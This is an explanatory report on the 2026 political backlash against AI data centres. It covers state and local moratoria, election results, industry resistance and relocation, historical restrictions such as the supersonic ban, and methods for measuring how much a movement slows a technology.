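A hypothetical example shows why towns would copy one another's moratoria on data centres. Suppose a developer will build in one of ten equally suitable towns, so each has a 10 percent chance of getting the data centre. If five towns adopt moratoria, the chance rises to 20 percent for each remaining town, and if eight do, it rises to 50 percent. A council that would accept a 10 percent chance may adopt its own moratorium when the chance reaches 50 percent.

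### New York's bill and the governor's order

Maine nearly adopted the first statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. New York's legislature passed its own version, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on 4 June.

Governor Kathy Hochul said in May that she wasn't considering a full moratorium, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). She didn't sign the bill when it passed. Instead, on 14 July, she issued a narrower executive order, which created the first statewide pause in the country. The table draws mainly on *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), a comparison of the bill and the order by the law firm DLA Piper.

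| | Bill passed on 4 June | Order of 14 July |
|---|---|---|
| What it pauses | New permits for large data centres | Some state environmental permits, but no local ones |
| Minimum size | 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts |
| Length | One year | Until the state completes an environmental review |
| Projects that can continue | Those already under construction | Those whose state permit applications were already complete |
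| Other requirements | Rules on clean energy, labour, public hearings and payments to host communities, some for much smaller data centres | State agencies must study the effects and consider new charges |
| Status in early December | Awaiting the governor's decision | In force |

Both measures exempt data centres used mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medical care. Hochul has described the order as lasting about a year, but Foley & Lardner (2026) notes that it sets no deadline. The length of the pause therefore depends on how long the review takes.

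The order affects a lot of planned capacity. In May, nearly 12 gigawatts of data-centre projects were waiting to connect to New York's grid, and more than 8 gigawatts of that had joined the queue in 2025.

Hochul made her moratorium a large part of her re-election campaign and won in November. She has until the end of the year to sign or veto the legislature's bill, which technology companies strongly oppose, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026) reported that supporters were still pressing her to sign it on 2 December.

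### The pause in Texas

Texas has 22.8 percent of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States, more than any other state, according to The National's analysis of data from the tracker Cleanview. The state's grid operator is considering requests to connect more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the most power Texas has ever used at once. About 90 percent of that is for data centres, according to La Nación's *Antes de que asuma Hinojosa*. Many of the requests must be speculative, since Texas could not supply nearly that much power.

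In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, called Texas the epicentre of AI development. In August 2026 he ordered an audit of every data centre trying to connect to the grid and paused approval of new connections until the audit was complete. The order didn't stop work on sites that already had a connection, and the state continued to issue environmental permits. Critics quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) said that his measures had no clear timeline or means of enforcement and did not apply to most mid-sized projects.

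On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to wait for the audit. Campaigners noticed in October that some permits for data-centre construction were still going through. The regulator suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

Abbott lost the election on 3 November. Ten days later his office told the regulator that the grid operator had finished collecting information on how data centres would affect communities. The regulator began approving permits again on 16 November, and one of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre near Brownsville. The grid operator was not due to report its findings until 10 December.

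Governors have other ways to discourage data centres. Arizona's Katie Hobbs got legislators to suspend a sales tax exemption for three years. In Oregon, Tina Kotek asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD calls a de facto moratorium (*Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*).

### The elections of November 2026

Opponents of data centres won almost every local vote on 3 November. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, and CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, 21 of them in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects, according to The Free Press Journal. The polling firm Redbud Consulting counted 47 measures in 12 states and found that voters had approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 places with complete results, according to an Associated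 Press report carried by KSL. For all of 2026, Ballotpedia counted 46 victories for tighter control out of 47, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*.

These results exaggerate the opposition somewhat, because campaigners tend to force a vote where they expect to win. But national polls show that most people don't want a data centre nearby. In September 2025, 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome one (Fortune, 2025). Gallup found in May 2026 that seven in ten disapproved of data centres in their communities, and in November about three-quarters of voters in the AP Voter Poll opposed a new one. The questions differed, so the size of the change is uncertain. Most Republicans in the CBS News exit poll were also opposed, though most of them still voted for Republican candidates.

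Democrats took control of Congress and won five governorships from Republicans, in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada. The five states together have 37 percent of the country's planned data-centre capacity. Three of the new governors made specific promises:

- In Texas, Hinojosa promised a moratorium on approvals until the legislature passes laws to protect residents. She also wants to end tax breaks for data centres and give communities a say in whether companies build them.
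- In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms said the day after the election that she would immediately sign an order pausing new construction, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*.
- In Ohio, Amy Acton promised to block any project that does not meet certain standards, according to the Associated Press. The National describes her promise as a pause on large data centres.

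Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and can probably impose a moratorium without the legislature. But she has said she doesn't think she can stop projects the state has already approved (Energy News Beat, *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*). She can't end tax breaks without the state Senate, which Republicans still control. More than half of the senators have backed a bill with rules on cooling, water use, grid connections and local tax relief. If the bill passes in the spring, she may have little reason to extend the moratorium.

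Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to the advertising tracker AdImpact. The total is more than 600 times what PauseAI spent in three and a half years.

### Whether data centres decided votes

The polls seem to differ on how much voters cared. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In the AP Voter Poll, about a quarter called AI data centres crucial, far fewer than called corruption or the cost of living highly important to their vote. Before the election, Wisconsin voters in a Marquette poll strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below living costs, immigration and the economy.

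Much of the conflict between the two exit polls comes from their questions. NBC's 56 percent combines "crucial" with "major", so the polls would agree if a quarter of voters chose "crucial" and another 31 percent chose "major". NBC also asked about AI in general, so a voter who feared losing a job to AI could answer yes without thinking about data centres. Voters could also call several issues major, so the 56 percent doesn't mean that data centres outranked any other issue.

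Few people probably chose a candidate for Congress because of data centres alone. Data Center Watch had found limited evidence in September that positions on data centres consistently decide elections. But the issue was also part of the larger one of living costs, since voters who were angry about those were often angry about electricity bills.

Politicians evidently believed the issue could hurt them. Abbott and Hochul changed their positions within months. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley first opposed any moratorium, then supported one after his Republican opponent for governor pressed him to take a harder line. Data Center Watch found that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor favoured stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 favoured bans or moratoria.

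In New Mexico, a statewide moratorium on data centres gained political support within five months. When Micaela Lara Cadena and three other Democrats proposed it in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival", according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). By December, an early backer of the state's largest data-centre project supported a moratorium, as did Deb Haaland, the governor-elect, who has promised to order a pause on her first day. Lara Cadena now fears that her new allies will weaken the rules that follow. The nuclear freeze movement had a similar problem when politicians took up its cause.

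### What has happened since the vote

Local governments have kept adopting restrictions. Boise, Idaho, approved a moratorium on very large data centres a week after the election, although nobody had applied to build one. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 2027. Denton, Texas, adopted a 90-day pause on 1 December, and neighbouring Fort Worth is considering one.

In Aurora, Colorado, the city council rejected a six-month moratorium in August and an indefinite one in October, then voted unanimously on 23 November for a pause on new data centres of up to ten months across much of the city. The same evening, the mayor announced that Vantage Data Centers had abandoned a 500-megawatt project there, the largest announced in Colorado. Residents then learned that, hours before the pause began, Microsoft had applied to build another data centre, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits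 Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback*.

Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest concentration of data centres, with 245 in operation or under construction. They are expected to bring the county $1.3 billion in 2027, or 40 percent of its revenue. County supervisors nevertheless voted seven to one, with one abstention, to stop accepting applications for new data centres and electrical substations until September 2027, according to Dnews. Amazon had already dropped a large project there in late October because of the county's opposition.

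State legislatures have been slower. In Illinois, negotiations over a 638-page bill on data centres' water and energy use broke down after the election. When asked which issues remained unresolved, the bill's sponsor said "everything", according to CBS News' *Data center inaction*. Negotiations that involve environmental groups, unions and developers are harder to manage than a vote of seven council members.

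### Construction has kept growing

None of this has yet reduced the amount of building. The capacity of American data centres under construction rose by 48 percent between December 2025 and June 2026, according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. At that pace, it would more than double in a year.

The figure isn't a pure measure of new building. Capacity under construction rises when developers start more projects, but also when they take longer to finish them:

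capacity under construction now = capacity six months ago + projects started − projects finished (or abandoned)

A nearly complete data centre that waits six months for a grid connection stays in the total, so delays could account for some of the 48 percent increase. An increase that large almost certainly includes many new projects too.

The count also ends in June, before New York's order, the pause in Texas and the elections. Moratoria mostly stop applications, so projects that already have permits continue. An expected moratorium can speed up building temporarily, because developers hurry to apply before it starts. Microsoft did this in Aurora, and companies in Texas have been trying to get approvals before Hinojosa takes office.

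The campaign against data centres has probably crossed the mobilisation threshold, unlike the campaign to pause AI. Towns with no proposed data centre are adopting moratoria because their neighbours have, and politicians who ignored the issue a year ago now compete over it. However, nobody has measured the strength of this feedback, and the advertising that gave the movement a large push from outside has now ended. If local moratoria keep spreading through 2027 without an election, the case for self-reinforcing growth will be much stronger.

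The campaign has crossed the constraint threshold in some places. Vantage's data centre in Aurora and Amazon's in Loudoun County will not go ahead. There is no sign that it has done so nationally, partly because a developer refused in one place can apply in another. The AP Voter Poll found more support for data centres in Wyoming, West Virginia, Louisiana and Mississippi than elsewhere.

The new governors could change this. Their states have 37 percent of planned capacity, but the effect will probably be smaller than that share because the promises in Texas, Georgia and Ohio mainly concern new projects, and Iowa and Nevada may not pause anything. Among Wall Street analysts, Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research thinks Hinojosa's victory could stall 13 gigawatts in Texas, while Stephen Dover of Franklin Templeton expects the expansion to slow, "but probably not a lot".

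If construction slows in 2027, it will be as hard to say how much the movement contributed as it is for the slowdown in American reactor construction. Technology shares fell in the week of the election partly because investors worried that borrowing for data centres was becoming more expensive.

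## How companies and governments resist, relocate and reverse restrictions

Companies know roughly how much money they lose when a technology is restricted, while the people the restriction protects may never notice it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group with a lot at stake therefore organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake.

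A hypothetical rule might cost five AI companies $2 billion each per year and give 260 million American adults annual benefits worth $20 billion in total. The public would gain twice as much as the companies lose, but each adult would gain only about $77, which hardly justifies spending an afternoon at a hearing. A company could justify spending $100 million on lobbying from one year's expected savings alone if that raised the chance of repeal by five percentage points.

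The neighbours of a data centre are an exception, because noise and dry wells harm a few people a great deal. This may help explain why town meetings about data centres are crowded.

### Who profits from AI

AI Impacts found it unclear who could have captured the value of more nuclear power or of geoengineering. It is much clearer who can capture the value of AI. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in September.

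Investment is larger still. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent in a year, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI and its partners Oracle and SoftBank have committed $500 billion to Stargate, a programme to build 10 gigawatts of data centres (OpenAI, 2025).

The two AI companies' combined revenue is less than a fifth of what the other four planned to spend in one year. Those four also spend on their other businesses, but much of the money is a bet on future AI revenue. A pause on new models would leave today's revenue mostly intact but threaten the future revenue, so investors have reason to fight even a restriction that takes no existing product off the market. Customers who save hours of work also benefit, and may side with the companies.

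### Acting early or acting late

Resistance to restrictions is weakest before a technology has investors and customers, but at that stage nobody knows enough about its harms to justify restricting it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the effects show up only when people deploy a technology widely and build their lives and businesses around it, which also makes it hard to change.

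Amodei, for example, came to favour slowing down only once models were advanced enough for researchers to learn about the dangers from them, and by then his company was preparing one of the largest stock market listings in history.

Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct. He also advised keeping several technical options open, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have undervalued. He preferred many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. By that standard AI is becoming harder to control, since Stargate's budget works out at $50 billion per gigawatt.

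The historian Thomas Hughes called a related idea technological momentum. In a 1969 study he followed engineers at the German chemical company BASF who had learned to combine hydrogen with other substances under high pressure. They first used the method to make ammonia, which Germany needed for explosives in the First World War. After the war, the company looked for other uses for its skilled staff and costly equipment, and settled on making petrol from coal. Cheap oil then made the petrol uncompetitive. In December 1933 IG Farben, the company BASF had merged into, signed a contract in which the Nazi government guaranteed the price. Hughes argued that the engineers' commitment to their technology helped explain the deal.

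Hughes argued that society can shape a technological system while it is young, but that the system gains influence over society as it matures. He still thought its momentum could change direction if many parts of the system came under pressure at once. For example, American carmakers began to build smaller cars in the 1970s under combined pressure from expensive petrol, Japanese competition and new environmental laws.

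The two theories have somewhat different implications for when a movement should act. If Collingridge is right, it should act before the evidence is in, and must persuade people by appealing to values or caution, because trigger events tend to come too late to help. If Hughes is right, a late movement can still redirect a technology, provided that there is also pressure from something else, such as costly electricity or nervous lenders. Germany closed valuable reactors decades after building them, so late control is possible for a country willing to accept the loss.

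### Companies go elsewhere

A company that faces opposition in one town can try another. In *Trouble in Store*, Ingram, Yue and Rao (2010) examined 1,599 new stores that Wal-Mart proposed between 1998 and 2005. Protesters opposed 563 of them, and 65 percent of those never opened. The figures imply that only about 19 percent of the unopposed proposals failed.

Wal-Mart could not tell in advance where people would protest. A statistical model that used data on each town's politics, education and existing activist groups identified only about a third of the protests. So the company proposed stores partly to find out. It tended to withdraw if a protest suggested further opposition, for instance when local organisations led it or protesters in a nearby town had already won. It was more likely to persist where a store was likely to be especially profitable.

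Wal-Mart opened 1,040 stores in eight years even though protesters defeated most of the proposals they fought. Failed proposals cost little compared with a store. A proposal cost about $150,000, while a store could cost more than $10 million. If 65 percent of proposals succeed, a company needs about 1.5 proposals per store, at a cost of $230,000. If every proposal drew protests and the success rate fell to 35 percent, it would need 2.9 proposals, at a cost of $430,000. The extra $200,000 is 2 percent of the cost of a $10 million store.

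AI companies have also had many places to choose from. OpenAI and its partners reviewed more than 300 proposals from over 30 states before announcing five Stargate sites in September 2025. Losing a fifth of those proposals would still have left about 240.

A data centre needs far more electricity than a shop, so the number of good sites is limited. More than 30 local governments in North Carolina have paused data centres since February 2026, according to Carolina Journal. Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation, a free-market think tank, told the newspaper that he doubts this will have much effect, because market conditions already rule out most places. A moratorium displaces nothing if the town has no spare power. It might matter in a town with a large substation, though Sanders expects it only to delay the project or send it to a neighbouring area.

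In EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation*, Brian Strawberry, chief economist at the construction consultancy FMI, predicts that data centres will get built "no matter what" and that local moratoria only decide where and on what terms. FMI's clients have an interest in that outcome. Still, a count by the property firm CBRE, cited in *Democrat wins will slow data center construction* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), supports him so far. Construction in eight large North American markets reached a record 7,481 megawatts in the first half of 2026, nearly 25 percent more than a year earlier.

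Strawberry also points out that a moratorium and a ten-year queue for a grid connection look the same to a developer. This suggests a limit to his argument, because if the places with available power refuse projects, a developer has to wait either for permission there or for a grid connection elsewhere.

Companies can also build abroad. In May 2025, before most of the American opposition existed, OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi. The most advanced American chips need an export licence to go there, so the US government could limit this kind of relocation.

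### Companies make concessions

Two days after the elections of November 2026, OpenAI published promises to towns that host its data centres. *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* (Bass, 2026) reports that the company had been working on them for months. OpenAI said it would avoid non-disclosure agreements, use less power at peak times and set goals for local hiring. *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres* (The Indian Express) reports that it also promised to pay the full cost of its electricity and the infrastructure needed to supply it, and to give financial guarantees in case it cancels a project. It said each site would have a water plan and an independent noise study.

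These promises address many of the residents' complaints and cost little compared with the project. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $530 million at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. Even if the company paid 20 percent more so that households paid nothing extra, it would add about $105 million a year to a project that costs $50 billion to build. A year's delay would probably cost the company much more.

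The promises cover only future sites that OpenAI owns and operates. Oracle is developing several of the Stargate sites, and it isn't clear that the promises would cover sites like these. OpenAI also wants governments to write similar commitments into law. That would bind its competitors too, so OpenAI would not be at a disadvantage for having gone first.

Meta, Microsoft and Google have made comparable pledges, and Anthropic said in February that it would cover electricity price increases caused by its data centres. Concessions like these could split the opposition, because they give residents who mainly object to higher bills less reason to attend the next meeting but do nothing to address objections to AI itself.

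### Companies fund candidates

The AI industry's main political committee in 2026 was Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. They wanted light federal regulation in place of state laws. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), the group copied a method that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry two years earlier. Its advertisements discussed immigration or the economy and often didn't mention AI.

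Another network, Public First, supported candidates who wanted stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First's fundraising arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. One AI company therefore financed much of the opposition to the others, although Olson's argument suggests that the industry would pay for only one side.

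NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of the time, but many were running in safe seats. Its best-known victory came in June, when it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely avoided supporting candidates directly in the general election. A committee linked to Leading the Future did spend heavily on Darline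 Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, and she lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

The victory over Bores also had a downside. Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governor's race and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

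The industry can benefit from this spending without a majority, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so supporters of AI regulation need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 67 Senate votes to override him.

### Companies look for a higher law

A company that loses in a town can ask a higher level of government to overrule the town. Lawyers call such overruling pre-emption. Truthout's *As Cities Try to Regulate Data Centers, More States Work to Block* reports that at least nine states have considered 12 bills to limit local control of data centres or AI in the past two years. Several follow a model written by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts state laws. West Virginia has passed a law limiting local control.

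Supporters of new housing have used the same method with some success, because state legislators often favour growth more than town councils do. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that it is unlikely to work for data centres, since governors are now restricting them too.

Existing law helps developers where local governments have little power. In Hood County, Texas, commissioners rejected a moratorium after a state senator threatened legal action, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* (2026) reports that they later approved a data centre without conditions because its developer threatened to sue. The county attorney told the local broadcaster KERA that the commissioners were only upholding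 the law.

Hill County replaced its moratorium with an approval process that may still be onerous, according to The National Law Review's *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause*. The company that sued had also claimed compensation under the US Constitution, arguing that the moratorium made its rights to buy 800 acres worthless. If a court accepted that argument, moratoriums would become expensive for counties across the country. Chip Joslin of neighbouring Somervell County saw some benefit even in Hill County's failed moratorium, because it had led several developers to negotiate.

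At the federal level, the industry's main aim has been to override state laws on AI itself. It has not succeeded so far:

- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would override burdensome state laws.
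- In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override some of them.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these steps is a statute. Pressure can still work without one. In May, for example, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker version while Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it and before any court had ruled.

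The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the original version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author has not agreed, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats take over the House in January, so the industry is now less likely to get a federal law that weakens state rules.

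There is even less support for overriding local decisions on data centres. In its March proposal, the White House said Congress should leave these decisions to local authorities (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). In August Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, introduced a bill to forbid federal agencies from overriding them (WKAR, *Barrett legislation would bar federal override of local data center decisions*, 2026). Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants to protect towns from being overridden by their own states as well (Engadget, *Ro Khanna calls for the right to oppose data centers*).

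If the mood changes, there is a precedent for federal law limiting local restrictions. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let local governments decide where mobile phone masts could go, but barred them from refusing a mast because of its radio emissions if those emissions met federal limits. Residents could still object to how a mast looked, but many had objected because they feared the emissions, and councils could no longer refuse a compliant mast for that reason.

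### "China would not stop"

One reason governments resist restrictions is that a rival might not adopt them. West Virginia's law cites the race with China. Two Republican legislators in North Carolina asked whether residents wanted data from their phones and doorbells stored in China. Leading the Future and Amodei, who disagree about regulation, both warn against letting China win.

The argument depends on several assumptions. China must be able to catch up, it must be willing to continue alone, and falling behind must be worse than the danger of both countries racing. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back if we do. If we race, assume that the rival races too. Holding back is then the better choice when

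q × (value of both holding back) + (1 − q) × (value of holding back alone) > value of racing

With invented values of 10 for both sides holding back, 0 for holding back alone and 4 for racing, holding back is the better choice only if q, the probability that the other side also holds back, is above 40 percent. Someone who thinks a race would probably end in disaster might value racing at 1, and would hold back if q were above 10 percent. So two people who agree on how likely China is to hold back can still disagree about a pause.

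Rival countries have sometimes held back. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and they kept the agreement but moved the tests underground. China imprisoned He Jiankui for editing embryos rather than trying to take the lead in that field. But the Soviet Union also signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Work in a laboratory is easier to hide than a nuclear test in the atmosphere, which leaves fallout that other countries can detect. AI falls in between, because satellite images can show a large data centre but not what it is computing.

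How fast China advances also depends partly on American policy. Lau and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped by then. Nvidia has since stopped shipping its H200 chip to China, and leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to this year's defence bill. A government that fears losing a race could slow its rival as well as speed up its own companies. China also makes its own chips, so export controls would not stop its progress.

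Even when a rival does continue, the country that stopped may lose little. In the 1960s, supporters of an American supersonic airliner warned that Britain and France were building Concorde and that the Soviet Union had the Tu-144. The United States gave up its project and its rivals went ahead, but only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. A lead in AI would probably be worth much more, although the airliner's supporters had also been confident about its value.

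### The return of supersonic flight

The American supersonic airliner had government money behind it and Boeing to build it, but flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a bang. In 1964 the government had jets produce more than 1,200 of these sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months. By the end, about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. The group was small, but it supplied arguments to larger environmental organisations and to senators who already disliked the airliner's cost.

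Congress ended funding for an American supersonic airliner in March 1971. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land, which confined Concorde mostly to transatlantic routes. Concorde also burned a great deal of fuel, so the ban was only one of its problems.

The ban outlasted both the campaign and Concorde, which retired in 2003. For years hardly anyone challenged it, because nobody had a supersonic airliner to sell. That changed with Boom Supersonic, an American start-up whose test aircraft broke the sound barrier in January 2025. The company said that at the right speed and altitude the boom would bend upwards and never reach the ground. In June Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the ban within 180 days and to set a noise standard in its place.

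The 1973 rule limited speed, although people objected to the noise. A noise limit would have protected them equally well and given engineers a reason to work on quieter aircraft decades earlier, and Boom would have had fewer grounds to object.

### City bans on facial recognition

Bans on facial recognition began to weaken much sooner. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other agencies from using the software. Boston, Portland and about a dozen other places followed within two years. Campaigners had good evidence that the software made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces, and the protests after George Floyd's death increased distrust of the police.

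Violent crime then rose, and some governments loosened their bans on facial recognition or let them expire. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 and let the police use it again for violent crimes in July 2022. Virginia in effect barred local police from using it in 2021 and permitted it with conditions a year later. Baltimore's ban had an expiry date and lapsed at the end of 2022.

Police also found ways around bans that stayed in force. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run facial recognition searches for them. This kind of displacement is easy, since sending a photograph takes seconds.

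### Why some restrictions lasted

The supersonic ban lasted for half a century and New Orleans' original facial recognition ban for 19 months, although both had public support when they began. One difference is that the supersonic ban left no industry to fight it, while facial recognition companies kept improving their product and selling it elsewhere, and police departments everywhere remained possible customers. The American nuclear case was closer to the supersonic one, because reactor builders had little strength to fight back until data centres needed their power.

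How easily people could do without the technology also mattered. Passengers could take a slower aircraft, and shoppers could buy food made with ordinary soya. Police chiefs facing a rise in murders could argue that they had no equally fast way to identify suspects, whether or not that was true.

Restrictions also last longer if others can tell when someone breaks them. Everyone under a supersonic aircraft would hear it, but the public can't tell when a police officer asks a colleague in the next county to do what a local ban forbids. Breaches of a limit on building data centres would be easy to notice, while breaches of a limit on training AI models would be harder to detect unless inspectors could examine the computers.

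Finally, temporary restrictions expire unless they are renewed. Most data-centre moratoria last a year or less, so their supporters will soon have to win again. Trenton, Ohio, adopted a permanent ban in November 2026, when about 80 percent of voters approved a charter amendment prohibiting data centres that need more than 25 megawatts. The council can't undo this without another public vote. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that the property developer Prologis sued nine days after the election. Prologis had already obtained permits for a 250-megawatt data centre there and says it has substantially built it. Even if Prologis wins, the ban could still apply to later developers.

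## How to measure the slowdown a movement caused

A ban can last for decades and barely slow a technology, if companies had little use for the technology or could build it elsewhere. To find out what a movement achieved, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it:

slowdown caused = progress without the movement − progress with it

Every estimate of a movement's effect includes a guess about how the technology would have progressed without the movement, which researchers call the counterfactual. For example, nobody can count the reactors that American utilities would have ordered in the 1970s if there had been no protests.

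### From blocked projects to delayed progress

The capacity a movement blocks can be much larger than the capacity a country loses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that residents defeat ten data centres with a combined capacity of 5 gigawatts, in a country that would otherwise have had 20 gigawatts by the end of the year. Campaigners can truthfully say they blocked capacity equivalent to a quarter of the country's total. But developers would have dropped 1 gigawatt of speculative applications anyway, and they build 3 of the remaining 4 gigawatts in other towns before the year ends. The country has therefore lost 1 gigawatt, or 5 percent.

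The effect on technical progress may be even smaller. If capacity doubles every year, the country reaches 19 gigawatts only 27 days later. AI developers could shorten this delay by cutting their least useful computing, such as free services for casual users, and keeping their training runs going. The delay could also exceed 27 days if the lost site was the only one large enough for a particular training run.

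Data Center Watch's $68 billion figure is a total for blocked and delayed projects, so it gives little idea of how much those blocks and delays slow AI development.

### Ways to estimate what would have happened

One method is to compare countries, as Schurman and Munro did with Britain and the United States for GM food. But countries differ in many ways besides their movements. Even the 18 democracies in Kolb's study are too few to separate the effect of protest from the effects of energy prices, courts and state ownership.

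Comparing one country before and after a movement grew avoids some of these differences, but other things change over time too. Developers cancelled about 1,891 American power projects, with 266 gigawatts of capacity, in one year, according to a count by the tracker Cleanview that the Washington Examiner reported. The Examiner named the Trump administration's crackdown on renewable energy, local opposition and the growing cost of grid connections as pressures. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 266 gigawatts to whichever pressure the researcher was studying. Developers may also rush to apply before a moratorium, which raises the "before" figure and exaggerates the fall in applications.

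Researchers often combine the two methods:

estimated effect = change where there was a movement − change where there was none

Suppose that construction starts fall from 100 to 70 in states with moratoria and from 100 to 90 in the others. The estimated effect is 20 lost projects, on the assumption that starts in the first group would also have fallen to 90 without the moratoria. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hits both groups equally, such as higher interest rates, but not the effect of projects moving from one group to the other. If both groups would have fallen to 85 without the moratoria, and 5 projects moved from the first group to the second, the country lost only 10 projects, half the estimate.

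Another approach is to match each opposed project with a similar unopposed one, because a raw comparison can mislead when the two groups differ in other ways. *Prevalence and predictors of wind energy opposition in North America* (Stokes, Franzblau and colleagues, 2023) reports that opposed wind farms in the United States had an average capacity of 110 megawatts, compared with 70 for unopposed ones, and stood in areas with more white residents. A bigger wind farm may be harder to finance or connect to the grid even without opposition, so it should be compared with one of similar size.

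However, researchers can match projects only on characteristics they can observe. Opponents may pick projects that are already in trouble, and a weak developer's problems seldom appear in public data. The timing of protest causes a similar problem. Scheidel, Del Bene and colleagues (2020), in *Environmental conflicts and defenders*, found that opponents who mobilised before a project began saw it cancelled in 17 percent of cases, about twice as often as those who started later. Early protest may well work better, but a project that has not begun is also cheaper to abandon for any reason.

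Close votes would allow a fairer comparison, because a town that narrowly approves a ban probably resembles one that narrowly rejects one. But American opponents of data centres won almost every local vote in 2026, so there are hardly any rejected bans to study.

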